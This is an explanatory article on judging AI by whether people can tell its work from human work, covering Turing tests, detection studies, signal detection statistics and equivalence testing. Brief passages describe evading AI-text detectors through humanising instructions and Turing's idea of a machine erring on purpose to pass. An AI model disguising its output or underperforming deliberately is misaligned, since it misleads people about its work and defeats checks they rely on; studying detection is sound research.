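# Indistinguishability from Human Work as a Test of AI Quality

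## What does it mean for machine work to pass as human work?

One common way to assess an AI system is to mix its work with work by people and ask judges which is which. Researchers have run such studies on essays, pictures, computer programs and medical notes. When the judges do no better than chance, people often conclude that the AI works as well as a person. Whether that follows depends on what question the judges answered and how much they could check.

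Suppose a program listens to a medical appointment about knee pain and drafts the doctor's note: three weeks of pain, worse on stairs, takes ibuprofen, no drug allergies. The note reads like every other one in the file, but during the visit the patient mentioned that penicillin once gave her hives. Someone could ask whether the doctor or the program wrote the note, which note is better if the doctor also wrote one, and whether the program's note is true.

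Researchers use three kinds of study to compare machine work with human work. In a human-or-AI test, judges say whether a person or an AI made a piece of work. In a preference test, they choose the better of two pieces without being asked who made either. In a quality rating, they score a piece on stated criteria, such as accuracy or thoroughness. The judges are usually blinded, meaning they aren't told who or what made the piece.

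The knee note would probably pass a human-or-AI test, since doctors often write "no drug allergies." A judge who compared it with the doctor's own version might notice that the two disagree about penicillin, but would need a recording of the visit to tell which was right.

The share of people who mistake a machine's picture for a human's can differ from the share who prefer it. In *Human or Machine*, Noll (1966) showed 100 people a reproduction of Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* and a semi-random picture that a computer had plotted in a similar style. Only 28% correctly identified the computer's picture, well below chance, so most took it for the Mondrian. A smaller majority, 59%, preferred it.

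Most of the AI systems in recent studies are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, piece by piece. Developers often adapt them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, such as one hospital's notes. The judge can also be a program, called a detector, that estimates whether AI made a given work.

### From conversation to finished work

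The British mathematician Alan Turing brought the question of authorship to prominence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

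Questioning matters a great deal in Turing's test. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, and may follow up on the answer. Turing likened the test to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet why their sonnet says "a summer's day" and whether "a spring day" would do as well.

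Researchers soon ran versions of the test in which the judges asked no questions. Kenneth Colby's group at Stanford had written PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients …*, had eight psychiatrists each interview the program and a real patient by teletype, without telling them that one was a simulation. They then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists and asked which was which. Of those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists and 32 of 67 computer scientists were right, which is about what guessing would produce, although both groups had some claim to expertise. Colby and Hilf conceded, however, that the program would fail if such judges conducted the interviews themselves, because its grasp of language and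 ideas was too limited.

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for human-like programs, brought back live conversation but restricted it. At the first contest, in Boston on 8 November 1991, ten judges drawn from the public conversed by terminal with six programs and two people. Shieber (1994), who served as a referee, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that each conversation was kept to one topic and that judges could not use "trickery or guile". The winning program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges took the program for a person. Shieber thought the choice of topic explained the success, because a nonsensical reply counts as whimsy. He made the same point about PARRY, since a paranoid patient may also give irrelevant replies. When he asked the winning programmer how to expose the program, the man suggested typing gibberish to see whether the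 program repeated it later, which the rules forbade.

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (2003) proposed a harder test, aimed at quality. The human player is a member of the US National Academies, and the judge is another member from the same field, such as astrophysics. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The contest covers three fields, and the program succeeds if in at least one of them the judge cannot reliably tell it from the scientist. Unlike the Loebner contest, this design requires excellent human work and a judge who knows enough to press on the weak points.

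Most current tests of essays, images and notes are more like Colby and Hilf's, in that the judge receives a finished piece and cannot question its author. Someone judging the knee note, for example, cannot ask whether the patient mentioned antibiotics.

### Why evaluators adopted the test

A program can mark thousands of sums against an answer key because each sum has one right answer. Essays, photo captions and even lists of what is in a photo have no such key. For the same photo, one person may list the dog, the bench and the tree, while another lists the lake and the boats, and both are correct. To score such work, an evaluator must either write down what makes it good, which is slow and open to dispute, or find some other standard.

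Human work is the obvious standard to compare AI output with, because there is plenty of it and it is often what the AI's output would replace. The evaluator also doesn't have to write a marking scheme for a human-or-AI test, since a judge can say whether a caption seems human without explaining what makes a caption good. Feigenbaum liked Turing's test partly because it used "the unarticulated criteria of a human judge".

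*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a University of Cambridge AI centre, describes a new article in *Science*. According to the article, the field largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but the test's focus on human likeness still shapes how people discuss progress in AI.

### A large test across six tasks

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to measure imitation. It came from the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, with collaborators elsewhere, and was first released in 2022 and revised in September 2025. The researchers collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. Three tasks were mainly about language (captioning an image, giving a word that a cue word brings to mind, and holding a conversation) and three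 were about vision (naming the main colour of an image, naming three things in it, and moving the eyes across it). The researchers ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In each test, a judge saw an answer and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. Half the answers were human, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged AI | Average |
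|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

These are averages over many models, some quite simple. When the researchers had a single later model, ChatGPT-4o, do all six tasks, judges' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 56%. Judges with expertise in AI were better than others at recognising machine answers, but no better at recognising human ones.

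The conversation result changed sharply once judges could ask questions. In a live version on a phone app, each judge questioned a person and the model GPT-3.5-Turbo, then said which was which. The judges were right every time. The perfect score overstates how much questioning helps, though, because some of their success came from easy clues. The model sometimes announced that it was an AI program, and the length and timing of its replies differed from a person's. With a different model, Llama 3, and its safeguards switched off, 28 new judges made some mistakes in conversations of up to eight exchanges, but they did better the longer they talked.

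Programs also found differences that people missed. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the text of the answers. A caption classifier correctly identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the AI ones without seeing the images. On word associations, the AI judge caught 91% of the machine-made answers and people caught 47%, according to *Can You Spot the Bot?*, a plain-language summary of the study from the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who had no such training. When the researchers trained a caption classifier on only the few examples that human judges had received, the humans did better. Still, the text did contain regularities that a trained classifier could use. Of the conversation models, Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier.

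A claim that nobody can tell machine work from human work needs to specify the judges. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines passing relative to a given judge. An imitator passes if that judge's success rate is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin above guessing. The same imitator may fail with a different judge.

### Can a piece pass and still be bad?

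Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they measured only imitation. In their example, people mistake a mostly hidden dog in a photograph for a wolf. A program that also answers "wolf" has imitated them well, even though the answer is wrong.

Their captioning data support the same conclusion. Of two captioning models, GIT scored higher than BLIP on the standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP imitated people better. Those measures are a rough stand-in for quality because they mostly reward overlap with captions that people wrote. Across the models, they had little relation to how well a model fooled the judges.

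Mitropolsky and colleagues found a contrasting result. They had nine language models imitate one another, with the imitated model acting as judge, and the resulting ranking broadly agreed with standard tests of ability. The most likely reason for the difference is that their judges, unlike judges given a finished caption, could set problems in science and logic. A weak model cannot fake solutions to these for long.

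People expected passing as human work to show quality partly because of an argument borrowed from Turing. As Shieber sets it out, the argument starts from the uncontroversial premise that people are intelligent, as their conversation shows. If a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, the machine must count as intelligent too. The same argument about clinic notes would need the premise that people write good ones, but some do not, as any doctor who has taken over a colleague's patients knows. A machine note that judges cannot tell from a careless human note may be careless too.

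An evaluator can make the premise hold by choosing the human work carefully, as Feigenbaum did with his academicians. But the judge must also be able to notice the differences that matter, and choosing better human work doesn't help with that. The knee note would still pass among notes by the best doctors in the country, because it omits the penicillin, and a judge who sees only the note can't tell that it is missing.

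Good work can also be easy to recognise as a machine's, so failing to pass as human work does not show that the work is bad. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does, and he called this objection to his test "a very strong one". He replied that the objection would not matter for a machine that did play the imitation game well. Passing is then a sufficient sign of intelligence but not a necessary one, which is also how Shieber reads Turing. Feigenbaum applied the point to quality, writing that a computer far beyond human ability would be easy to tell from an elite scientist because it would offer sound theories that no human had yet reached.

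At the first Loebner contest, three of the ten judges mistook Cynthia Clay, one of the two human participants, for a computer. She talked about Shakespeare, and at least one of the three judged her to be a computer because no human would know that much about him.

Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could expose a machine by its "deadly accuracy" on a few sums. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would get some sums wrong on purpose. These mistakes would make it more likely to pass but worse at arithmetic. So when judges identify a piece as AI work, an evaluator still has to find out how they could tell. They might recognise a clinic note because it is more complete than one a hurried doctor would write, which is not a fault.

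## How is a human-or-AI test run, and what can its numbers show?

The main result of a human-or-AI test is usually the judges' accuracy, the share of pieces they label correctly. Accuracy depends on both the AI system and how the researchers set up the test, so two teams could test the same system and report 50% and 80% without either making a mistake.

### Design choices that raise or lower accuracy

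Researchers can show judges one piece at a time, or a human piece and an AI piece together. Pairs are easier because judges can compare the two pieces and know that exactly one is AI work. Even a judge who takes everything for human has to pick one as AI. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, found that people were 57% accurate on single texts and 78% accurate on social media comments shown side by side. The comments were different material from the single texts, so the gap does not measure the effect of pairing alone.

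Results also depend on what researchers tell the judges. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 recent studies, describes one in which 21 women chatted with a partner who was either a person or a program. Those who knew beforehand that they might be talking to a program identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, and the others 52%. The wording of the question can also affect results. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by an OpenAI model. Some judges had to find the AI's answer and others the person's. The judges looking for the AI did better, although the two tasks are logically the same.

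The choice of judges can matter more than either. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), non-experts scored close to chance on news-style articles, while five people with a lot of experience of AI writing were highly accurate. An average over many judges can hide such people. Chein and colleagues' participants averaged 57%, but the best tenth were right more than 70% of the time. Knowledge of the subject seems to help less reliably than familiarity with AI output. In *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), graduate students and professionals were no better than beginners at judging whether a student or an AI had written beginner-level code.

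Practice usually raises accuracy if judges learn the right answers as they go. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group who were told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for those who got their results only at the end. Judges without immediate feedback made the most errors when they felt surest. A few of them were consistently wrong, probably because they had noticed a real difference between the texts but misjudged which kind of author it pointed to.

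Brief training helps less. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) describes three kinds for judges of text by GPT-3, an older model: written instructions, labelled examples and side-by-side comparisons. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that this training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), the journal version of the Czech study, mentions an earlier experiment with online profiles in which judges did not improve even with feedback. Long sessions can also cancel the benefit of practice. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, accuracy fell after about 30 items and tired judges increasingly answered "fake".

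Longer pieces are easier to identify because each extra sentence may contain another clue. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that many detectors add up evidence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A common measure of a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), the AUC of three detectors rose from about 0.85 on 25 characters of academic text to nearly 1 on 400 characters. A result for one-line comments is therefore weak evidence about ten-page reports.

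Researchers must then choose which human and AI pieces to compare. If the human essays are about gardening and the AI essays are about tax, judges can learn to sort by topic. Careful researchers match the two sets, which removes such clues and lowers the judges' accuracy. Milička and colleagues, for example, took the first 500 words of an existing text, had a model continue it, and compared the result with the real continuation.

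Whether a detector seems to work can depend on where the human text comes from. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues tried a simple detector on text by GPT-2, an early language model. An earlier team had reported an AUC of 0.87 for the same detector, using human text from children's books, newspapers and scientific abstracts. Ippolito and colleagues instead used human text from web pages like those GPT-2 had learned from, and the AUC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

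Changing how the AI pieces are produced can raise people's accuracy while lowering a program's. When Ippolito and colleagues let GPT-2 choose only among the 40 likeliest next words, people were right 64% of the time and the best detector 88%. With a looser rule that allowed more unusual words, people improved to 77% and the detector fell to 81%. People notice odd words, while a program can count how often common ones occur. Showing only the best of many AI outputs will also lower accuracy, and the result then applies only to outputs selected the same way.

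Matching can remove differences in quality along with irrelevant clues. Zhao and colleagues showed judges only correct answers, so that mistakes would not reveal the author. In their first experiment, 295 of 400 human answers and 119 of 120 answers by the model GPT-4 were correct, but the judges could not see this difference. Excluding wrong answers was sensible for a study of style, though it meant that nobody could use the judges' accuracy in identifying authors to compare the quality of the answers.

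Formatting is another clue that researchers may remove, since headings, bullet points or unusual quotation marks can identify a chatbot. Milička and colleagues stripped out formatting characters, standardised the quotation marks and trimmed each text to about 100 words. Wang and colleagues split their system's code into small steps that resembled typing, because it wrote whole functions at once while real students type line by line. Such cleaning lowers the judges' accuracy. This suits a test of content, but readers who see the uncleaned work may recognise it as AI-written more easily than the judges did.

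Finally, some of the "human" pieces may be AI work. If a fifth of them are, and they are of the same kind as the pieces in the AI set, a judge who would otherwise score 70% scores 66%, because the mislabelled pieces look no different from the AI set.

### Hits, false alarms and bias

Accuracy depends on both how well judges can distinguish the two kinds of work and how willing they are to say "AI". Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure these separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI pieces that judges call AI, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human pieces that they call AI.

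*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) shows why both rates are necessary. Judges called the AI-altered posts AI 276 times and human 275 times, and they called the human-written posts AI 48 times and human 144 times. Leaving out the "don't know" answers, H is 50% and F is 25%. The judges said "AI" twice as often for altered posts as for human-written ones, so they could tell the posts apart to some degree, although H alone would suggest they were guessing. They also leaned towards answering "human", which lowered their overall accuracy a lot because there were three times as many altered posts as human-written ones. If "don't know" counts as wrong, they were right only 49% of the time.

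The theory assumes that each piece gives the judge an impression of how AI-like it is. These impressions vary, forming one bell curve for human pieces and another, of the same width, for AI pieces. The judge says "AI" whenever the impression passes some threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the LinkedIn posts, d′ is 0.00 − (−0.67), or about 0.7. The position of the threshold has its own measure:

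c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A judge who favours neither answer has a c of 0. The LinkedIn judges' c is about +0.34, and the plus sign means they favoured "human". Some researchers instead count it as a hit when a judge calls a human piece "human", which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

A judge who is told that most of the pieces are AI work should move the threshold and say "AI" more often. This changes H, F and c, but in theory not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies this check to language-model judges by telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are by AI. Very small samples need a correction because z is infinite when H or F is 0% or 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each total.

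A d′ of 0 means judges can't tell the two kinds apart, and 3 is close to perfect. Chein and colleagues' judges averaged 0.40 on single texts. People judging real and synthetic faces reached 0.90 in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, and people judging human and generic AI voices reached 1.30 in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*.

If a test uses equal numbers of human and AI pieces and judges have no bias toward either answer, d′ can be converted into accuracy. Accuracy is Φ(d′/2) on single pieces and Φ(d′/√2) on pairs, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. It is higher on pairs because judges have evidence from both pieces. The d′ of 0.40 in Chein and colleagues' study corresponds to 58% on single texts and about 61% on pairs. Pairing alone would therefore have raised accuracy by only a few points, so most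 of the jump to 78% must have come from the comments themselves. Chein and colleagues suggest that comments contain more obvious stylistic clues.

### A worked example with slides

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SLIDEFORGE*, 2026) built SlideForge, a system that takes presentation slides apart and rebuilds them with every element still editable. As one check on the results, they showed eight people single slides and asked whether each was human-made or AI-generated. Some slides were human originals, and others came from SlideForge, from an earlier research system called SlideCoder, or from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

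| Who made the slide | Judges called it AI | d′ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.6% | | |
| SlideForge | 10.7% | −0.52 | 0.175 |
| SlideCoder | 33.3% | 0.29 | 0.682 |
| Claude Code | 77.4% | 1.47 | below 0.0001 |

The false-alarm rate, F, comes from the human slides. It is 23.6%, so z(F) is −0.72. For Claude Code, the hit rate, H, is 77.4% and z(H) is 0.75, so d′ is 0.75 + 0.72 = 1.47. An unbiased judge with that d′ would be right about 77% of the time on single slides and 85% on pairs. Without the human slides, nobody could interpret the 77.4%, because some judges call nearly everything AI.

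For SlideForge, z(10.7%) is −1.24 and d′ is −1.24 + 0.72 = −0.52. d′ is negative because the judges called SlideForge's slides AI less often than they called human slides AI. If those rates held up in a larger study, people could tell the two kinds of slides apart but would label them the wrong way round. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be about 44%, and reversing every verdict would raise it to about 56%. Noll's participants made the same kind of mistake when most of them took the computer's picture for the Mondrian.

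The study is too small to show that this happened with SlideForge. The p-value of 0.175 means that if judges were equally likely to call both kinds of slide AI, a gap at least this large would occur about 17.5% of the time. The percentages most likely correspond to 3 of 28 SlideForge slides and 17 of 72 human ones. With those counts, the 95% interval for d′ runs from about −1.2 to +0.2, which includes both a strong reversal and no difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence that SlideForge's slides are easier to detect as AI work than human ones. The data support that conclusion but don't show that the slides are indistinguishable.

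A larger or more consistent sample can show that d′ is truly negative. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* reports an average d′ of −0.077 for 37 children, which is small but significantly below zero. The children were only 43% accurate on faces because they tended to mistake AI faces for real ones.

### Why failing to beat chance is not enough

A small study can miss a large difference between judges' accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers often conclude that people cannot tell human work from AI work when accuracy isn't significantly above 50%, but that result alone doesn't show it. If judges get 55 of 100 independent judgments right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy is about 45% to 65%. If their true accuracy is 60%, a study of that size will fail to detect that it is above 50% about half the time.

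Of the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed, 17 expressed no confidence that people could beat chance. They reported accuracies from 28% to 67%. The 67% came from six people judging half-marathon training plans. If each person counts as one observation, as in Ramos's calculations, the 95% interval is roughly 30% to 90%. The 28% came from language teachers judging translations. They were significantly worse than chance at identifying the machine's work, which is different from being unable to tell it from human work.

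*Can Humans Tell?* makes the same faulty inference from better data. People rated how likely each news text was to be machine-written, and the ratings for human and machine texts did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). The paper treats this as confirmation that people cannot tell the two apart. Its 2,318 judgments could have supported a more precise claim. The difference was about 0.04 standard deviations, with a rough 90% interval of −0.03 to 0.10. If the judgments were independent, that would rule out all but a very small average difference.

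An equivalence test is the proper way to support this kind of claim. The researcher starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as some margin, rather than zero as in an ordinary test, and looks for evidence that it is smaller. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. The researcher fixes the margin before the experiment, say ±5 points around 50%, and then runs two tests, one for whether accuracy is above 45% and one for whether it is below 55%. Both must succeed at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

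This takes many more judgments than most studies collect. Suppose that true accuracy is exactly 50% and the researcher wants a 90% chance of passing (the test's power). The number of independent judgments is then about:

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,080

The 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at 50%. One 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the other from the 90% power. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. If true accuracy is 52% instead of 50%, the study needs about 2,400 judgments, because true accuracy is closer to the upper limit.

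Wang and colleagues are among the few who ran such a test. Their system, BEAGLE, imitates students learning to program, including their mistakes. In 852 judgments, 71 people were right 52.8% of the time, with a d′ of 0.15. The result passed with a margin of ±0.3 in d′ (p = 0.038). A d′ of 0.3 corresponds to 56% accuracy, so this margin is about ±6 points. The 90% interval for accuracy runs from 50.0% to 55.6%, so the same data would have failed with a ±5-point margin, which is why a claim that a result is equivalent to chance should always state the margin used.

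No single margin is right for every test. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which compares AI and human labelling of data, bases its margin on how much the human labellers differ from one another. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the narrowest margin that the data would pass instead of choosing one, and leaves readers to decide whether it is narrow enough. For BEAGLE, the narrowest passing margin would be about ±5.6 points.

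These calculations also assume that judgments are independent, which they rarely are. Each judge in Wang and colleagues' study made about 12 judgments, and a judge's skill, or a mistaken theory about how to spot AI work, will tend to affect many of them in the same way. If each judge makes m judgments and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same judge, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 12 judgments each and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.55, so a test that would have needed 1,080 judgments needs about 1,680.

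Using the same pieces in many comparisons can also make a result look more certain than it is. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would scan their work. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54.1% of the time. Tabach calculates that the probability of such a result by guessing is 0.00024, but the calculation treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent. If two or three of the warned writers happened to have a more personal style, adding judges who read the same pieces would make the result look more certain without showing that the warning had any effect. The study would need more writers to show that.

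### The best possible judge

The result of even a well-run equivalence test applies only to the judges who took part. Zhao and colleagues point out that people may fail to tell human texts from AI texts either because the texts contain no information about who wrote them or because people overlook that information. A better judge could beat chance only in the second case.

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much information there is for telling AI work from human work. For any set of possible pieces, such as "all notes with a spelling mistake", we can compare the share of AI pieces that fall in the set with the share of human pieces that do. TV is the largest difference between the two shares that any set can give. It is 0 if the two kinds of work have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

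TV fixes the best accuracy that anyone can reach on single pieces. Suppose half the pieces are human, and let S be the set of pieces that a judge calls AI. The judge is right about the AI pieces inside S and the human pieces outside it. Writing AI(S) and Human(S) for the shares of each kind that fall inside S:

accuracy = ½ AI(S) + ½ [1 − Human(S)] = ½ + ½ [AI(S) − Human(S)]

Every judge, human or program, corresponds to a choice of S. A judge who sometimes guesses averages over several choices, and that average cannot beat the best of them. The largest possible value of the last bracket is TV, so the best judge's accuracy is ½ + TV/2.

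The formula also implies that if any judge reaches accuracy A, TV must be at least 2A − 1. On image captions, Zhang and colleagues' human judges averaged 57%, so TV was at least 0.14. Their trained classifier averaged 77.5% over human and AI captions, which raises that minimum to 0.55. The captions differed far more than the human result suggested. This argument requires testing the classifier on pieces outside its training data, and a cautious researcher would use the lower end of the interval for A.

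A detector that fails proves much less than one that succeeds, because a better detector may exist. No number of judges scoring 50% can show that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI work is zero.

Zhao and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to story answers by GPT-5. People could barely pick out the human answer (d′ = 0.27) and did somewhat better at picking out the AI one (0.77). GPT-5, acting as judge, reached about 2 on both tasks. These values are based on a few judgments of each pair, so they are not comparable with the d′ values for single pieces. A simple statistical model using 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, told the human answer from the AI one in 92.5% of pairs. Two pieces provide more evidence than one, so accuracy on pairs implies a smaller minimum TV than the same accuracy on single pieces, but 92.5% still implies a TV of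 at least 0.61.

So people missed differences that could have helped them identify the AI's answers. Many still relied on length, which had distinguished the older GPT-4's answers from human ones but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. GPT-5's answers instead differed in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Neither makes an answer to a question about a story much better or worse, so a large total variation distance (TV) does not imply a large difference in quality.

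### How a serious difference can almost disappear

A small TV does not imply a small difference in quality either. Suppose that 2% of doctors' notes and 8% of AI notes contain a serious error, and the notes are otherwise alike. The set that separates them best is "notes with a serious error", so TV is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 and the best possible accuracy is 53%.

To reach it, a judge must spot every error, call those notes AI and call all the others human. With 100 notes of each kind, that judge is right about 8 AI notes and 98 human ones, or 106 out of 200. The AI makes four times as many serious errors, but most of its notes have none, and on those the judge can do nothing but guess. (A judge who saw many notes from the same source together would do better.)

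A study would need about 2,200 independent judgments for an 80% chance of showing that 53% accuracy differs from 50%. If judges catch only half of the errors, their accuracy would be at most 51.5%, and the study would need about 8,700 judgments. An equivalence test with a ±5-point margin would not help, because 53% lies within that margin and, with enough judgments, the AI would pass as equivalent to the doctors.

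d′ also overstates how well a judge could do in this example. The only clue is either present or absent, so no change of threshold can bring accuracy above 53%. With H at 8% and F at 2%, d′ is 0.65, which would mean that an unbiased judge could score 63% if the evidence followed the two bell curves that d′ assumes.

Comparing the error rates directly requires a much smaller sample. If qualified people check each note for serious errors, about 410 notes, half by doctors and half by the AI, give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 8%. But as with the knee patient's note, the checkers would need recordings of the visits to find what the notes leave out.

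## Can people tell AI writing and art from human work?

Studies disagree about whether people can recognise AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, ratings from 1,054 people showed no reliable difference between news texts written by humans and those written by six language models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had five people vote on whether a human or AI wrote each of 300 articles, and the majority vote was wrong about only one. Both results can be right because the studies used very different judges.

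Most other results lie between these two. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 people about 500 texts in ten genres, half of the texts written by people, and about 59% of the answers were correct. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, looked for the upper limit of human accuracy, and their 19 annotators averaged 87.6%. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, an online quiz about customer reviews, had 7,066 scored responses by July 2026, with an average score of 9.71 out of 15. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and other choices and identified the source with better than chance accuracy, but below 75%.

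| Judges | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,054 participants | News texts | No reliable difference |
| 4 people who did not write with AI | 60 articles under 1,000 words | 52% correct |
| 214 participants | 500 texts in 10 genres | About 59% correct |
| Visitors to an online quiz | Customer reviews | 65% correct |
| 19 annotators | 16 datasets in 9 languages | 87.6% correct |
| 5 people who often wrote with AI | 300 articles under 1,000 words | 91% correct |
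| The same 5, by majority vote | The same 300 articles | 99.7% correct |

### Experience with AI writing

Russell and colleagues first hired five freelancers with varied backgrounds and gave them the same 60 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the freelancers did not use AI for writing. They labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI-made, but also about 52% of the human articles, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The fifth edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes.

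The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well on the same articles. On average, the five experts caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, a d′ of a little over 3. Experience probably explains the difference, since the researchers recruited people for it and all of them had the skill. Five people are too few to show how common the skill is among those who write with AI.

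The experts received no training or feedback during the study, although immediate feedback had helped the Czech judges in Milička and colleagues' experiment. The experts' everyday use of AI may have served the same purpose. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts knows which paragraphs the chatbot wrote and which are their own, and sees hundreds of such examples over a year.

Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* had little chance to learn because they made about two judgments each on average. Those who reported more expertise in the subject were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). In Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, participants judged about 37 texts each, but the researchers found a learning effect of only 0.1 to 0.2%, which they considered negligible.

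Confidence is a poor way to identify people who are good at telling AI work from human work. In a study by Russell and colleagues, non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.39.

### Length, genre and the instructions given to the model

The extra clues in a longer text help only a judge who knows what to look for. The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study read the same articles as the experts, most of them far longer than a social media post, and still did little better than guessing. Length may explain some of the differences between the other studies' results, but those studies also used different judges and genres, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to length.

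Kalashnikova and colleagues found that people recognised AI work more easily in structured and factual formats than in more complex genres. Yet the participants in *Can Humans Tell?* failed to distinguish AI from human writing in news, a factual genre, while Russell and colleagues' experts did very well on similar material. In these studies, at least, the judge's experience mattered more than the genre.

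The two larger studies also disagree about whether the choice of model affects people's accuracy. It did in Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, but in *Can Humans Tell?*, people did no better with small, freely available models than with large ones. This could happen even if some models wrote much worse than others, because judges who can't recognise any AI text will find all models equally difficult.

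Users can make AI text harder to recognise by changing their instructions. Wang, Xing and colleagues found that AI texts differed from human ones mainly in being less concrete, less varied and less sensitive to cultural nuance. Explaining these differences to the models narrowed but did not close the gaps in more than half of the cases. A developer can go further and fine-tune a model on one author's books.

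Russell and colleagues tried two ways of making AI-written articles harder to detect. They had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles, which made almost no difference to how well the experts detected them. They also instructed o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, to write in a way that would seem human, but the experts' majority vote still identified all 30 of these articles as AI-written. The instructions worked much better against some detection programs. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles but only 23% of those written to seem human. Pangram, a commercial detector, still caught at least 90% of them.

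Detectors sometimes do better than people. On Kalashnikova and colleagues' texts, two detectors reached 88%, almost 30 points above the human judges. The judges were also slightly inclined to answer "human".

### Clues that help and clues that mislead

Russell and colleagues asked their judges to explain every answer. The explanations show that experts and non-experts often noticed the same features but interpreted them differently. Non-experts took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experts knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, although people make more grammatical mistakes. They treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI too, and so mistook many human articles for AI writing.

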